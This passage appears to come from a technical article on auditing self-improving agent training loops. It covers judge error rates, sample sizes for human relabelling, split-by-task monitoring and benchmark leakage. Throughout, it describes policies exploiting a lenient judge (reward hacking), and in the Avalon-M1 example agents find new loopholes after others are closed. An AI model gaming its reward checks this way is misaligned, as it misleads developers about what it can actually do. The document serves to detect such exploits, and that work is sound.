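A flat score doesn't show whether the policy is exploiting the judge, practising useless tasks or forgetting old skills as it learns new ones. Scores can also reveal a problem late. When Pu and colleagues tested a slightly leaky gate, it distorted training while held-out scores barely moved.

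Small changes in success rate are hard to detect with a small set of tasks. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% with 80% power takes about 1,470 independent attempts before the change and as many after it. Executable checks make that many attempts practical, but running 139 tasks ten times each gives a precise score only for those tasks and provides little evidence about skills they don't require.

### Relabelling measures the judge

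The second method is a human audit, in which people label a sample of the loop's own attempts without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing their labels with the verdicts gives the judge's error rates on the tasks the proposer is writing now. The comparison doesn't show whether those tasks are worth learning. When Bailey and colleagues trained without target theorems, for example, Lean's verdicts were reliable, but the extra practice didn't help.

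Developers have to repeat this audit because a judge's error rates depend on which model's work it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, 1 minus the sum of Mistral Large's two error rates as a judge was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the more accurate model look worse, with a confidence interval that appeared to rule out the true result.

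A policy can differ in the same way between early and late training. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the true success rate by subtracting the judge's false positive rate from the judged success rate, then dividing by the difference between the judge's true and false positive rates. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* applies the same correction to individual rewards.

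Suppose an audit at the start finds that the judge has a 5% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate. Judged success then rises from 36% to 40%, and correcting for the original error rates gives a rise in true success from 36% to 41%. But if the false positive rate has grown to 15%, true success has fallen to 33%.

Human labels contain errors too. In the outside set that Rosset and colleagues used, two annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 of the 106 attempts before seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning. One annotator described giving too much credit to work that looked methodical. In one case, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. In another, it applied the right filters to find the cheapest suitable Porsche, then chose a car that wasn't the cheapest. Rosset and colleagues also had an expert recheck 30 attempts that another benchmark's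 annotators had labelled successful, and the expert counted eight as failures.

Judges probably accept many of the same near misses that people do. If people and the judge both accept a failure, the audit records agreement and underestimates the judge's false positive rate. Rosset and colleagues collected an independent label from each annotator before showing them the judge's reasoning, to measure its influence on them.

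### How many attempts an audit needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the false positive rate has risen from 5% to 10% between two rounds. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, which correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula:

**failures per sample = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430**

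Each sample needs about 430 attempts that truly failed, because only a failed attempt can be a false positive. If the policy succeeds 30% of the time, people have to label about 614 randomly chosen attempts to find that many failures. At 47 minutes per attempt, the labeling takes about 480 hours per sample.

The audits of ACuRL used 96 attempts per round. If two thirds of those attempts were failures, a comparison of two rounds would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in a rate measured on the failures. The rate would have to reach roughly 21% for the chance of detection to be 80%.

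Labelling only accepted attempts is cheaper, but it answers a different question. A random sample can show what share of failures the judge accepts, while a sample of accepted attempts shows what share of them are failures. The second figure also depends on how often the policy succeeds:

| | Earlier round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| True success | 20% | 50% |
| Successes rejected | 10% | 10% |
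| Failures accepted | 5% | 15% |
| Accepted attempts that are failures | 18% | 14% |

The false positive rate has tripled, but an audit of accepted attempts would make the judge appear to have improved. If true success stayed at 30%, about 250 accepted attempts per round would be enough to detect a rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 10%. This smaller sample is enough only if the policy does not improve, and training is meant to improve it.

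A sample of accepted attempts is still useful for checking what the policy learns from. To estimate both error rates, people also have to label some rejected attempts, and the developer has to weight the accepted and rejected groups by how common they are. The best division of labels depends on the policy. With a 5% false positive rate, a 10% false negative rate and a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty implies that about 87% of labels should go to attempts that truly failed. Nobody knows in advance which attempts those are, but most rejected attempts will be true failures.

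### Looking for rare exploits

A random sample can easily miss a new exploit. If one attempt in 1,000 contains it, a sample of 614 attempts has a 46% chance of including at least one example. Developers can supplement the random sample with a targeted search, but they can't use the attempts found that way to estimate how common an error is.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes such a search during the training of cooperating agents. Every one to three days, its developers scanned between 10,000 and 100,000 recorded sessions for warning signs, such as many identical scores. They also examined what the three best-scoring sessions in each environment had produced. They had audited the environments before training, but still made 305 fixes during the run. When the developers closed one loophole, the agents often found another, which is a further reason to keep searching.

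A model can help people choose which attempts to audit. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, uses a model to find unreliable verdicts and possible reward hacking, and revises the model's instructions as the policy's behaviour changes. After each revision, the model must catch at least 95% of known exploits and wrongly flag fewer than 5% of clean samples. If 10 of 1,000 attempts contained an exploit, a model at those limits would flag about 59 attempts for people to check, and nine or ten of those would contain an exploit. The thresholds only cover kinds of exploit that the developers already know, so people still need to check some attempts that the model doesn't flag.

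### Why averages can mislead

An average over all tasks can hide a failure in one area. One of Pu and colleagues' runs collapsed on its own type of task while its broader average stayed near the starting value. Averages can also hide a judge's problems. Suppose the judge accepts 5% of failures in each of ten programs, and the policy then learns an exploit that raises the rate in the spreadsheet program to 50%. If failures are spread evenly across the programs, the overall rate rises only to 9.5%. The change is much easier to see when the spreadsheet program is counted separately. In a sample of 430 failures, about 43 come from that program, and the judge would now accept about 21 of them, up from about two.

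Splitting the results by task type also helps distinguish an exploit from a drifting proposer. Suppose the judge accepts 2% of failures on file tasks and 20% on web tasks, and neither rate changes. If web tasks grow from 10% to 50% of all failures, the overall rate rises from 3.8% to 11%. It rises because more of the failures now come from tasks that the judge grades leniently, not because the policy has found a new exploit. The remedy is to change the gate or the proposer, or to improve the judge on web tasks.

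Checking more categories produces more false alarms. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Testing each at the 0.5% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but makes small changes harder to detect. A developer can instead keep the 5% level and, when a program's result is unusual, label more attempts from that program before deciding whether to stop the run.

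### How the safeguards wear out

Held-out tasks become less independent each time their results influence the loop. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 139 held-out tasks, and every checkpoint has a true success rate of 40%. If their random errors are independent, the best checkpoint will score about 48% on average. Checkpoints from one run usually make similar mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but picking the highest score still favours lucky checkpoints. Using held-out failures to choose what the proposer writes is worse, because the test then guides training. Developers who need human tasks for these decisions should keep a separate set for the final evaluation.

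Test tasks can also leak into the proposals. The model that writes tasks may have seen a public benchmark during its original training, or its prompt may contain examples from one. Even if proposals worded like benchmark tasks are removed, a copy with a new file name and different numbers could pass, as repeated questions did in R-Zero. A filter for desktop tasks should also compare the starting files and the required final state. If scores rise on a public benchmark but not on newly written tasks of the same kind, leakage is a likely explanation.

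Even a secret set can go out of date. The proposer may start proposing tasks for programs that the set doesn't cover, or the policy may improve until it completes nearly every task and the score has little room to rise. People can add tasks that match the current proposals and keep the old ones for comparison. At the pace of Wang's experts, 50 new tasks would take 10 to 17 working days. The developer also has to run earlier checkpoints on the new tasks, because otherwise a change in the score might only reflect a difference in difficulty between the old and new tasks.

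### Signals to log each round

Each signal is more useful when split by program or task type. The signals that need human labels can share one random sample of attempts.

| Signal | Change to look for | Failure it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Judged success, and true success on held-out human tasks | The first rises while the second stalls or falls | Exploitation of the judge, easier proposals or forgetting |
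| False positive rate on relabelled attempts | A rise within one task type | A blind spot that the policy has learned to exploit |
| False negative rate on relabelled attempts | A rise | A judge that rejects new but valid ways of completing a task |
| Share of sampled proposals that people find clear and possible | A fall | A proposer that writes vague or impossible tasks |
| Share of proposals from each task type | Growth of a few types | Curriculum collapse, or drift toward leniently judged tasks |
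| Share of proposals that the gate admits | A fall toward zero | A loop that is running out of usable tasks |
| Share of tasks on which every attempt gets the same verdict | A rise | Tasks that are too easy or too hard, or attempts that have become too uniform |
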